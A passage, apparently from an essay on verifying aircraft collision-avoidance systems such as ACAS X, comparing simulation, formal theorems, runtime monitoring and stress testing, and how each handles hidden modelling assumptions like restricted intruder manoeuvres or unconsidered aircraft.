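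Simulation is open to the same objection. The million encounters come from a statistical model of air traffic, and the simulated pilots from another model. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too little data to build such a model, so engineers rely on expert judgement. But a simulation's assumptions are scattered through thousands of lines of code, while a theorem's premises and definitions must include every assumption its proof uses. This makes a theorem's assumptions easier to find and compare with flight records, and a runtime monitor can check some of them during flight.

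This answers the objection only for assumptions that someone thinks to question. Cleaveland and colleagues criticised earlier analyses of ACAS X for severely restricting the intruder's manoeuvres, a restriction they could identify because it was written in the models. But a theorem does not mention cases that the modellers never considered, such as a helicopter. Stress testing can help because its simulator may include behaviour that the theorem leaves out. For each of the theorem's assumptions, testers can also search for the most likely encounter that breaks it and check whether the aircraft still miss each other.
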